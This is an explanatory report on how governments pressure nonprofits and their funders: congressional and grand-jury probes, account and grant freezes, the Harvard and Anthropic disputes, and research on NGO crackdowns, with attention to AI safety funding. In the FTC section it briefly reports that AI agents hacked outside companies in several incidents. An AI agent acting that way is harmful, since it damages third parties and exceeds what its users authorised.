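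Prosecutors are reportedly investigating the same network. Nomani (2026), in the Fox News story *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*, cited unnamed sources who said a Manhattan grand jury had issued subpoenas. They said that Jay Clayton, the US attorney there, had opened the case with the approval of Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, and that Singham's wife, Jodie Evans, a co-founder of the anti-war group Code Pink, was also a target. In July, CBS News' *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated* (2026) confirmed the investigation through several sources of its own and reported that it had begun with possible breaches of FARA. The investigation's existence is fairly certain because two newsrooms reported it from separate sources. The evidence is still secret, and neither report mentioned charges. Grand juries can also end without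 charging anyone and without a public announcement.

Each inquiry makes the other more dangerous for the groups. Smith praised the Justice Department for "following the money", and nothing prevents his committee from giving documents to prosecutors. A lawyer who might otherwise have advised a client to cooperate with Congress has a strong reason to advise silence while a grand jury is sitting.

### The Southern Poverty Law Center

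The SPLC case has gone the furthest of the four. According to ICNL, the SPLC is charged with wire fraud, lying to a federally insured bank and conspiring to launder money. The charges concern a former programme that paid informants inside extremist organisations. Prosecutors allege that the group used donations to pay leaders of violent hate groups. The SPLC, which built its reputation on suing and exposing such groups, has pleaded not guilty. On 23 April 2026, soon after the indictment, the House Judiciary Committee asked it for documents about the programme.

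It isn't fraud for a charity to pay informants, and the FBI also pays them. To prove wire fraud, prosecutors have to show that the SPLC deliberately deceived people to obtain their money. A donor who gave money to fight the Ku Klux Klan might be appalled that some of it went to a Klan leader, or might think buying inside information was a sensible way to fight the Klan. The case is therefore likely to depend on what the SPLC told its donors and its bank about the payments. If the SPLC hid the payments behind false names or accounts, the government's case is much stronger than the political background suggests.

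The grand jury's finding of probable cause also gives the case a firmer legal basis than the FTC's demand to Media Matters had, although grand jurors hear only the prosecutor's side. The finding makes a retaliation lawsuit very hard to win, but the SPLC can still ask the trial judge to dismiss the charges as selective prosecution. It would need to show that prosecutors spared similar organisations with different views, which defendants almost never manage to do.

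The three big sponsors of donor-advised funds suspended grants to the SPLC before any trial. An acquittal would not bring back the donations the SPLC loses in the meantime.

### Protection for donor lists

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from the state, and a judge ordered it to hand over the names of its members there. The NAACP refused and was fined $100,000 for contempt. It showed that members had lost jobs and faced threats after their names became public. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), its first decision protecting membership lists, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that forced disclosure would violate members' freedom of association and that Alabama's reasons were not strong enough to justify it. State courts still kept the organisation out of Alabama until 1964.

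*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended this protection to charities whose donors face less danger. California required every charity that raised money in the state to give it the confidential list of large donors that the charity files with the IRS. The state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of these lists online, and it had hardly ever used them to start a fraud investigation. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. A state that demands donors' names must have an important interest and tailor its demand narrowly to that interest, and a group need not prove that its own donors would suffer reprisals.

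The ruling offers limited protection against an investigation of a single group. One of the majority's objections was that California could have subpoenaed a particular charity when it suspected fraud. An attorney general who gives a plausible reason for demanding one AI policy group's donor list is using the method the Court preferred. The group could still argue that the reason is a pretext or that the demand is too broad.

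### Protection against coercion

Officials who cannot punish a group directly may pressure the businesses that serve it. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she also privately told Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to drop it, but they may not threaten those others in order to punish or suppress the group's speech.

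Judges look at the official's tone and power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A senator who calls a foundation's AI grants foolish is only giving an opinion. A Treasury official who tells a donor-advised fund that its own audit will go better if it drops a grantee is probably breaking the law. Such conversations are hard to discover because they are private and a frightened sponsor has little reason to reveal them. Victims may also be unable to recover damages. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

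### Weaker protection against Congress

These cases all concerned state officials. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, and in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) the Supreme Court held that this protection covers issuing subpoenas. A Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed the bank records of a group that ran coffeehouses near military bases and opposed the Vietnam War. The group argued that the aim was to expose its donors, but the justices ruled that courts could not stop the subcommittee.

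An organisation that wants to challenge a House subpoena therefore usually has to refuse to comply and raise its objections as a defence if prosecutors charge it with contempt. Few directors want to risk prison to test a constitutional argument. If the subpoena goes to a bank or the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, the nonprofit may not have that choice, because the other institution holds the records and can hand them over. A committee that wanted to know who funds AI safety research would learn more from a few large sponsors than from dozens of research groups.

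The First Amendment still applies to Congress in a contempt case. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957) the Court overturned the conviction of a union organiser because a House committee had not made clear how its questions related to its subject. Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, it voted five to four to uphold the conviction of a teacher who would not say whether he was a Communist. In 1963 the president of the NAACP's Miami branch won his case after refusing to consult the branch's membership list when answering a Florida legislative committee's questions. The Court sided with him because the committee had no real evidence tying the branch to Communism.

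The Singham groups rely on *Watkins* and the donor cases, and argue that Smith keeps changing his purpose, so they cannot judge which questions are relevant. The House Ways and Means Committee replied that an inquiry naturally becomes more focused as investigators learn more, and that *NAACP* and *Bonta* involved demands "untethered to any legitimate governmental interest". This misreads *Bonta*, where the Court accepted that California had an important interest in preventing charity fraud but objected to how broadly the state had pursued it. The committee's better argument is that, unlike the Florida legislators, it can point to tens of millions of dollars from a named donor and has asked only about foreign donors. A court would probably let the committee have the financial records, but might object if Smith asked journalists about their reporting.

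### Who holds the subpoena power from January 2027

The House elected in the midterms of 3 November 2026 first meets in January 2027. House subpoenas lapse when the House that issued them ends, so the Singham demands expire unless the next committee reissues them. Contempt cases that the House has already sent to prosecutors can continue.

The majority party chairs every House committee and so controls its subpoenas. If Democrats win a majority, they will take over that power from Smith and the other Republican chairmen and could drop the Singham inquiry. Otherwise, Republicans keep it and can send the same demands to the same groups within weeks. Unlike the House, the Senate does not begin anew every two years, but its majority also picks the committee chairs.

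In 2018 the Republican-led House Natural Resources Committee asked four large environmental groups, including Earthjustice and the Natural Resources Defense Council, whether they should have registered as foreign agents. The inquiry stopped when Democrats took over the committee in 2019, according to ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*. In 2023, with Republicans back in control, the committee opened a similar one. A group should therefore keep its records in order even after an inquiry ends, because another hostile chairman may open a new one.

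Democrats who controlled a committee could also demand the administration's own records, such as the Treasury's reported "blueprint" for revoking exemptions, which Wyden and Warnock could only request. The committee could not stop the FTC, the IRS or the state attorneys general. The Justice Department is handling the Manhattan grand jury investigation and the case against the SPLC, and it remains under Trump until January 2029 whichever party controls Congress.

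## Pressure through banks, public money and donors' businesses

A government can make a nonprofit run out of money without revoking its tax exemption or charging it with a crime. Officials can freeze its bank accounts, cancel its public grants or damage the company that made its donors rich. Each of these takes far less preparation than revoking an exemption, and the money often stops before a judge has considered the government's reasons.

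### Bank accounts

On 10 September 2020 Amnesty International India, a human rights group, learned that the Enforcement Directorate, India's financial crime agency, had frozen all the group's bank accounts. Nineteen days later the group, which had already let its staff go, announced that it was halting its work in the country, as DW's *Amnesty International halts operations in India* (2020) reported.

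The directorate relied on money-laundering law, which lets an officer who records a reason to believe that property is linked to money laundering freeze it without first going to court. The officer then has 30 days to ask a separate authority to keep the freeze in place. The inquiry followed a case that federal police registered in November 2019, according to HuffPost India's *Amnesty International India halts operations*. Asian Voice's *Amnesty halts India operations following freezing of accounts* (2020) reported that the government denied any witch hunt and accused the group of breaking the law on foreign contributions. The home ministry said that Amnesty's British arm had sent money to India disguised as commercial investment. The group answered that its funds came from about 100,000 Indian donors, according to JURIST's *Amnesty International ceases work in India over government harassment*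 (2020).

Amnesty International blamed the freeze on two publications from August 2020, one on human rights in Jammu and Kashmir and one accusing the Delhi police of complicity in riots that killed at least 53 people. The police case was nine months old by then, so the publications can't have started the investigation, but they may help explain the timing of the freeze. In July 2022, almost two years after the group closed, the directorate fined it about 517 million rupees (roughly $6.5 million) under foreign exchange law.

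A total freeze works quickly because it stops salaries, rent and lawyers' fees on the same day. New donations don't help if they go into the same accounts.

The largest recent freeze in the United States involved $20 billion in public money that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had awarded to eight nonprofits for clean energy projects under a 2022 climate law. The money was held in accounts at Citibank, the government's financial agent. In February 2025 the FBI recommended a freeze, and Citibank stopped releasing the money. Denise Cheung, a senior federal prosecutor in Washington, resigned that month rather than order a freeze on evidence she thought insufficient.

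The EPA argued that the Biden administration had acted improperly by routing the grants through Citibank, according to the Washington Examiner's *EPA and climate groups battle in court*. On 11 March the EPA sent the nonprofits termination notices citing concerns about fraud, waste and the award process, and "misalignment with the Agency's priorities".

Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* reports that a district judge ordered Citibank to pay the nonprofits in April 2025, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit threw out that order in September, and the full court restored it on 4 August 2026. The full court's vote was 6–4, according to JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026). In a one-page judgment, *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), the majority found that the EPA had probably broken the 2022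 law by trying to take the money back "based solely on a policy disagreement".

Congress had repealed the relevant part of that law in July 2025, and the ten judges disagreed about the repeal's effect. Five thought it probably did not affect money already paid into the nonprofits' accounts. Four thought the EPA could probably now end the grants lawfully. The tenth thought courts probably could not make the agency spend other funds on running the programme.

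After the August ruling, the nonprofits still could not draw on the accounts. The court had put the order to pay on hold, and on 2 November the EPA and Citibank asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.* The hold lasts until the justices dispose of the case. In October the D.C. Circuit confirmed that the hold did not cover money that one grantee, the Coalition for Green Capital, had withdrawn before the hold began.

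The majority described the climate freeze as a policy dispute, not as punishment for speech, so it is a poor example of retaliation. Private donations in an ordinary bank account are also safer than these grants were. Officials would normally need a judge's warrant, a terrorism designation or a bank willing to act on a hint to freeze them. Under *NRA v. Vullo*, officials may not threaten the bank to punish a customer's speech.

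### Public grants and the Harvard dispute

According to The Intercept, at least 30% of American nonprofits receive federal grants, as do 55% of those with budgets over $5 million. Some depend heavily on public money. The Amica Center, which gives legal help to immigrants, gets about 70% of its funding from federal contracts.

The Trump administration sent Harvard a letter of demands on 3 April 2025 and a longer one on 11 April, according to the American Association of University Professors' *Plaintiffs Response Brief* (2026). Officials wanted changes to the university's governance, hiring and admissions, and an outside audit of the range of viewpoints on campus. They said Harvard had been too slow to deal with antisemitism. The university refused on 14 April, and within hours the administration froze $2.2 billion in research grants. On 5 May the education secretary, Linda McMahon, told Harvard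 it would get no new grants, and agencies then began terminating its existing ones.

Trump also threatened the university's tax exemption, calling such status "a privilege" that many others had abused. This threat moved much more slowly, since the IRS usually needs months or years to revoke an exemption, while an agency can stop paying a grant in an afternoon.

Harvard sued on 21 April 2025 and asked for a quick final ruling instead of an emergency order. The two sides negotiated all summer without settling, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Research Funding Cuts Are Illegal, Judge Rules*. On 3 September Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were illegal retaliation for Harvard's refusal. She found that the research had little to do with discrimination against Jews, according to *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (Casey and Thanawala,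 2026). She wrote that even if officials had sincerely wanted to fight antisemitism, they could not do it "on the back of the First Amendment". Higher Ed Dive reported that she also blocked the ban on future grants.

The First Circuit heard the government's appeal on 5 October 2026, with nearly $2.7 billion at stake. Michael Velchik argued for the Justice Department that there is "no First Amendment right to money" and that a dispute over cancelled grants is a contract case for the Court of Federal Claims. The judges seemed sceptical, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). A second appeal that week concerned Harvard's right to enrol international students (Moody, *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings*, 2026).

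Velchik is right that nobody is entitled to a research grant, but the Supreme Court has held since 1972 that the government may not withdraw a benefit to punish speech, even a benefit it never had to give. His argument about the choice of court is a bigger threat to Harvard, and the EPA used it against the climate nonprofits too. The Court of Federal Claims can award money for a broken contract, but it generally cannot order an agency to restart a grant, and damages awarded years later would come too late to keep paying a laboratory's staff. In August 2025 the Supreme Court accepted much the same argument by five votes to four in a case about health research grants. Harvard has a better chance of avoiding that outcome because its main claim rests on the Constitution rather than the terms of its grants.

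The pressure has had some effect despite the ruling. Stoll (2026) noted in *Harvard Has No Entitlement to Federal Billions, Federal Lawyer Tells Appeals Court* that Harvard has made limited changes in the direction the government wanted while denouncing its methods. Most independent AI safety groups rely on private gifts, but a university AI safety laboratory could lose its federal grants over a dispute unrelated to AI.

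### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Officials can also affect private gifts by putting pressure on the companies that donors own. Shareholders of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, are expected to become some of the largest donors to AI safety work.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen the mass surveillance AI would make possible.

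Judge Rita Lin describes what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models as essential to national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

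A supply-chain risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier whose products might be open to sabotage. Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed.

In San Francisco, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that Trump and Hegseth had retaliated against the company for its speech and had acted without first giving it a hearing. The department's only justification was a four-page memorandum, which cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and the risk that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, the memorandum's author emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "we are very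 close here".

The D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the second law. In April, the court refused to suspend it, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September, the court upheld the designation 2–1 and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

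The two courts disagreed mainly about whether the department acted because of Anthropic's contract terms or because of its public criticism. The government pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that officials acted only after the company had refused their terms. Lin replied that the same restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the department had praised Claude and given Anthropic a security clearance. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public.

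The department had good reason to buy elsewhere after Anthropic refused its terms, and Lin agreed that it could. The refusal was a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor from using Claude in its unrelated civilian business. Lin blocked that ban and the order to all federal agencies. The September ruling concerned only the second designation, so the department could keep Anthropic out of its own purchases while the wider boycott stayed blocked.

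On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

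The measures hurt Anthropic's business in the few weeks before Lin's first order limited their effects. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic predicted that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic had an incentive to forecast large losses because it was suing for relief, but the government offered no evidence against the figures.

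### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Stanciuc 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The FTC's stated purpose is to find out whether the companies broke consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive conduct. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

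Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the same day the company was pitching its stock market listing to investors. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. It also told them the FTC inquiry could be costly and force changes to its models.

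The timing and some of the background look bad for the agency. In September a memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the adviser presented Amodei as a founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, and blamed the movement for an "AI-doom pipeline". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, also led the agency when it investigated Media Matters.

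But the evidence so far does not support calling the inquiry retaliation. AI agents had hacked outside companies in several incidents, which gave a consumer protection agency an obvious reason to ask questions. OpenAI received the same kind of demand on the same day, and the FTC said more organisations would receive them. Eight states also sued OpenAI that day under their own consumer protection laws. Most AI safety groups share Ferguson's stated view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. The inquiry would look more like retaliation if the agency quietly dropped OpenAI and the other companies but kept pursuing Anthropic.

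### From a company's value to a charity's grants

Investors care about what an inquiry or a lost contract will cost a company, whatever the officials' motives were. A resulting fall in the share price reduces the value of any shares a donor has pledged to charities.

Suppose an AI company has $10 billion of annual revenue and investors value it at 20 times that, or $200 billion. It has 2 billion shares, each worth $100. One of its founders has pledged 1 million shares to a fund for AI safety research. The company then loses government work worth $1 billion a year. Investors become more nervous and value it at 18 times its remaining $9 billion of revenue, or $162 billion, which is $81 a share. The founder still donates all 1 million shares, but the fund receives $81 million instead of $100 million.

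A delay can do more harm than a lower price. Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, and the company often has to approve the buyer. Insiders also usually agree not to sell for about six months after a listing. If the dispute pushes the listing back by a year, the fund waits 18 months for cash instead of six.

| | No dispute | Contract lost | Contract lost and listing delayed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
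| Share price | $100 | $81 | $81 |
| Value of the pledged shares | $100 million | $81 million | $81 million |
| Wait for cash | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months |

A research group with enough money for 12 months could keep operating until the grant arrived in the first two cases. In the third, it would have to lay people off or close six months before the money came, even though the pledge was still worth $81 million.

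The founder's choices can make the loss larger. A donor's tax deduction for listed shares generally depends on their price on the day of the gift, so a founder who expects the price to recover has a reason to wait. Founders may also avoid giving to the government's critics while the company needs an official's approval. Once a charity has received and sold the shares, neither a fall in their price nor a founder's reluctance to give affects the proceeds.

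Pressure doesn't always lower a company's value. The government told Lin that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began, and she answered that her injunction had kept the harm from taking full effect. Demand for AI could also have raised the price faster than the dispute lowered it. Charities would then get more than before but less than they would have without the dispute, and nobody could measure the loss. Only the company has a clear claim. A charity would struggle to sue over that loss because it depends on decisions by investors and donors.

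### How fast the money stops and how fast courts act

| Case | When the money stopped | First court relief | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International India | At once, September 2020 | None before it closed 19 days later | Fined in 2022 |
| Climate grants at Citibank | February 2025 | Two months later | Won in August 2026, but payments on hold |
| Harvard | Within hours of its refusal, April 2025 | Under five months later | Appeal heard in October 2026 |
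| Anthropic | Agencies began to leave the same day, February 2026 | 27 days later | One designation struck down, the other upheld |
| Gifts pledged in shares | Months or years after the pressure | Probably none for the charity | Depends on the share price and listing date |

American courts can act within weeks when the target has good lawyers and asks for emergency relief. Anthropic sued five days after it received the formal letter and got a court order 17 days later. But winning a first ruling may not get the money back. The climate nonprofits won one in April 2025, and 20 months later they still could not access the remaining money.

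Reserves therefore matter as much as the strength of the case. Harvard could wait five months for a judge to rule because it has an endowment of more than $50 billion. A group that relied on federal grants and had three months' reserves would have closed before the ruling. Gifts in shares give charities more warning, because a falling price or a postponed listing is public long before the cash fails to arrive. A careful grantee can use that time to cut spending or look for other donors.

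## What happened to organisations that came under pressure

Money helps an organisation outlast a court case, but Amnesty International India could not access the money it had, and it did not survive. Other groups lasted longer, and some are still working. It is not always clear which groups survived, because a group can keep its name and office but drop the work that angered the government, or lose its legal existence while its staff carry on from another country.

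### Ethiopia's cap on foreign funding

The most useful evidence comes from Ethiopia, where researchers could compare the number of registered organisations before and after a single law. In 2009 parliament passed the Charities and Societies Proclamation, which required any group working on rights to raise at least 90% of its money within Ethiopia. According to *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression* (2025), a review of research on such laws, the law also capped "administrative costs" at 30% of a group's budget without defining them, so officials could count free legal aid as administration.

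Most Ethiopian rights groups relied almost entirely on foreign grants. The law required them to raise at least 90% of their income locally. Suppose a group had an annual budget of $100,000 and raised $5,000 of it locally. It could then accept only about $560 from abroad, leaving it with about $5,560 a year. To keep the rest of its foreign money, it had to give up rights work.

Dupuy, Ron and Prakash found in *Who Survived?* (2015) that most local human rights groups disappeared. Only about a tenth of the 125 human rights groups registered under the new rules. Within two years the number of registered local organisations fell by a quarter, from 2,275 to 1,701, while the number of international organisations barely declined, from 266 to 262.

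Many of the groups that vanished were what Dupuy and colleagues call "briefcase" NGOs, sham organisations that form where foreign money is plentiful, so the Ethiopian government had a real problem to solve. But the loss of sham groups doesn't explain why rights groups did so much worse than everyone else. If all 125 rights groups were among the 2,275, the number of other local groups fell by only about a fifth.

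Most of the organisations that survived did work the government permitted or had a powerful foreign backer. Donor governments negotiated exemptions for their own programmes and funded democracy work through international organisations, while some stopped funding local groups in the same field. Even the international groups made concessions. Mercy Corps, an American aid organisation, gave up its conflict resolution work in the country.

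Ethiopia replaced the law with a far more liberal one in 2019, after a change of prime minister. ICNL later examined 11 Ethiopian organisations, and ten of them named restored foreign funding as a key benefit. The study could not include the rights groups that closed after 2009, so it cannot show how many of them recovered.

The improvement may not last either. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that in December 2024 the authorities lifted the suspension of two rights groups and reimposed it six days later, saying the groups had failed to "learn from past mistakes". In July 2025 Human Rights Watch warned that draft amendments would let officials ban foreign funding for work on governance and elections.

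### Staying open by changing the work

Ethiopian groups that stayed open usually did so by moving from politically sensitive subjects to technical projects and local services, according to INCLUDE, a research network on African development. Some also changed how they described themselves. ActionAid Ethiopia, whose mission had been to end "absolute poverty, inequality and denial of rights", rewrote its mission statement.

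DRG Links' *The effects of NGO repression* summarises research on Bangladesh and Zambia, which found that groups responded to restrictive laws by adjusting, resisting or disbanding. Some resisted by refusing to register as NGOs. Groups that adjusted stopped commenting on politics, worked with local officials instead of the central government, and carried out other people's plans rather than proposing their own.

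How an organisation fared depended heavily on its range of work. *Why Donors Donate*, which draws on the same research, notes that organisations with broad missions fell back on services and abandoned advocacy. Labour and human rights groups had less to fall back on, and many disbanded or gave up international campaigning. A charity that runs clinics and also lobbies for better health laws can stop lobbying and still treat patients. A group that exists to press for the regulation of AI companies has no other work to continue, though one that also does technical research might.

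Some organisations kept working on the same issues but changed their legal form. Several Russian environmental groups gave up their registration and carried on informally. The Ecological Union in St Petersburg earns income that does not depend on foreign grants by selling environmental certification to businesses. The Carnegie Endowment's *Civil Society Under Assault* describes groups in Russia, Egypt and Ethiopia looking for new funding and more resilient ways to organise.

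Self-censorship is harder to measure than closure, because an unwritten report leaves no record. A small sample of Canadian charity leaders described it to an interviewer during the audits of 2012 to 2016. Researchers partly avoided the measurement problem with a survey experiment in Cambodia, Uganda and Serbia, in which they described hypothetical communities to NGO leaders and varied how local officials behaved. *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression* reports that hostile official rhetoric made the leaders significantly less willing to work in a community. Real decisions may differ from answers about hypothetical places, but the results suggest that officials can deter NGOs from working in a place without passing a law or opening an investigation.

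### When governments choose legal restrictions

Ethiopia was one of many countries to restrict foreign money. In *Hands Off My Regime!* (2016), Dupuy, Ron and Prakash counted 39 of the world's 153 low- and middle-income countries that had adopted such laws. OpenGlobalRights' *What drives the crackdown on NGOs, and how can it be stopped?* gives the period of the count as 1993 to 2012 and links the laws to higher aid inflows. Governments seem to object more to foreign-funded groups once they have enough money to matter, and particularly around competitive elections.

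*The Assault on Civil Society* (Chaudhry, 2022) examines why governments sometimes restrict NGOs by law and sometimes attack them physically. It covers every country with at least 500,000 people from 1990 to 2013. Chaudhry coded the barriers NGOs faced in each country to registering, raising money and campaigning, and used Amnesty International's reports of abuses against activists to measure violence.

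Governments facing more competitive elections were more likely to restrict NGOs by law. Each step up a seven-point scale of electoral competition raised the odds of limits on foreign funding by about 31% and on NGOs' political activities by about 9%. Protests were linked to violence instead, with about 4% more recorded abuses of activists for each additional protest. Chaudhry argues that a government facing protests wants immediate results, while one worried about the next election has time to pass a law. A law also looks like ordinary regulation, so it provokes less anger at home and less criticism abroad than violence does.

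The statistics support only part of this argument. Chaudhry also expected governments facing protests to use fewer legal restrictions, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that. The Indian case study attributes the country's tougher foreign funding law of 2010 partly to the rise of the Aam Aadmi Party, but activists didn't found that party until 2012.

Democracies restricted NGOs less than autocracies did, but the gap depended on the type of restriction. Democracies limited foreign funding in about 2% of the years studied, compared with 14% for autocracies. They limited political activities in 18% of years, compared with 29% for autocracies. An advocacy group in a democracy therefore has more reason to expect rules about what it may say than a ban on foreign grants. Such rules usually leave the group time to hire a lawyer, change its work or move.

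### How donor governments reacted

A group under pressure may not be able to rely on its foreign funders. *Do donors reduce bilateral aid to countries with restrictive NGO laws?* (Dupuy and Prakash, 2018) covers 134 countries that received aid between 1993 and 2012. After a country restricted foreign funding of NGOs, direct aid from other governments fell by 32%. Aid from multilateral bodies such as the World Bank did not change, probably because they mostly pay governments rather than NGOs.

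The fall remained after the researchers allowed for changes in democracy and civil liberties. They concluded that donors were reacting more to the loss of the groups that had delivered their aid than to general political decline. The study cannot rule out every other explanation, since a government that passes such a law may also do other things that donors dislike.

Donors cut funding for advocacy the most. According to *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression*, the donor governments that had given the most to democracy and civil society reduced that funding by more than 70% for years after a new restriction. Their aid for schools, health and water changed much less, so the government that passed the restriction kept most of the aid it wanted. *Are Donors Really Responding?* (2023), which covers aid from 1981 to 2012, also describes donors moving money away from sensitive subjects rather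 than leaving a country. An advocacy group could therefore lose some grants because the law blocked them and others because donors stopped offering them.

### Whether harassment makes individuals give more

Individual donors might react differently, because a crackdown can look like proof that a charity is doing something important. Chaudhry and Heiss found some support for this in *Dynamics of International Giving* (2020). They described a charity to 531 Americans recruited online in March 2018 and told half of them that it faced legal restrictions abroad. Among people who already tended to give, those told about the restrictions offered substantially more. The effect was largest for privately funded human rights groups.

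The participants were not spending their own money, and the typical offer was only $10. The online appendix to *Dynamics of International Giving* shows no clear effect of the restrictions on how likely people were to give at all. About 82% of the participants said they gave to charity at least once a year, far above the national figure of roughly half.

*Navigating Hostility* (Chaudhry, Dotson and Heiss, 2025), a larger experiment, suggested the opposite. It surveyed 1,016 Americans who regularly gave to charity, and asked each of them 12 times to choose one of three international charities or none. The researchers randomly varied six features, including the charity's name, its finances and its relationship with the government of the country where it worked. Compared with a friendly relationship, a government crackdown lowered a charity's chance of being chosen by about 10 percentage points,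 and criticism by officials lowered it by about 7. The researchers had predicted that a crackdown would attract donors.

Financial transparency raised the chance by a similar amount.

| Relationship with the host government | Chosen if not transparent | Chosen if transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 25% | 37% |
| Criticised by the government | 19% | 29% |
| Under a crackdown | 16% | 25% |

Donors favoured a transparent charity under a crackdown as much as a secretive one on good terms with the government. Open accounts may reassure donors that officials are attacking the charity for its work and not for fraud. Donors also preferred charities with many small supporters to those that, like most AI safety groups, have a few wealthy ones.

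The two experiments are compatible because their participants faced different choices. Someone considering a single charity may see a crackdown as a sign of need, while someone comparing three may see it as a reason to choose a safer one. Real donors are usually closer to the second situation. The later experiment also had a larger, more representative sample, so it deserves more weight.

All the participants in both experiments imagined a foreign government that had no power over them. Neither experiment tested what donors do when their own government attacks a group they fund, which is the case that matters most to an American group with a few large funders. Those donors have stronger reasons to stop giving than anyone in the experiments did, because a foundation also has to consider its tax status and a donor who owns a company has to consider the company's contracts.

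### Leaving the country

George Soros founded Central European University (CEU) in 1991. By 2017 it had about 1,400 students in Budapest and awarded both American and Hungarian degrees. That April the Hungarian parliament passed a law requiring a university from outside the European Economic Area to teach in its home country as well, and requiring the two governments to sign an agreement about the university. CEU had no American campus. It arranged to teach at Bard College in New York State, and state officials negotiated an agreement, but the Hungarian government never signed it. In December 2018 CEU announced that it would move its American degree programmes to Vienna, where it began teaching the following September.

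The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on 6 October 2020 that the law broke Hungary's international trade commitments and violated academic freedom. By then the law was three and a half years old and CEU had been teaching in Vienna for a year. Hungary amended the law in 2021, but the university stayed in Vienna, apart from a research institute in Budapest. It could not have waited for the judgment, because it had to recruit students every year and applicants needed to know whether their degree would still exist. The ruling helped other foreign universities in the EU more, because they can now rely on it.

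Soros's Open Society Foundations left Budapest more quickly. In May 2018 they announced they would move their international work and staff to Berlin, citing an increasingly repressive climate. The Budapest office had more than 100 staff. The government was preparing bills it called "Stop Soros", and in June parliament passed a law that criminalised some help for asylum seekers. A grantmaker needs little more than staff, bank accounts and a legal home, so the foundations could keep funding Hungarian groups from Germany.

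The move protected the Open Society Foundations much better than their grantees, who still had to work under Hungarian law. In 2023, during a reorganisation, the foundations told staff that they would largely withdraw from work inside the European Union. European groups that had kept their grants through years of official hostility now faced losing them for reasons unrelated to Orbán.

Organisations that serve people in one place gain less from moving. AMERA, a London charity, gave free legal help to refugees in Egypt and relied on money from Comic Relief, a British foundation. After the 2011 uprisings, Egyptian officials began to strictly enforce their limits on foreign funding. In 2014 AMERA closed its Cairo office and turned to projects in Britain. It would count as a surviving organisation, even though refugees in Cairo had lost its legal help.

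### Closure in Russia

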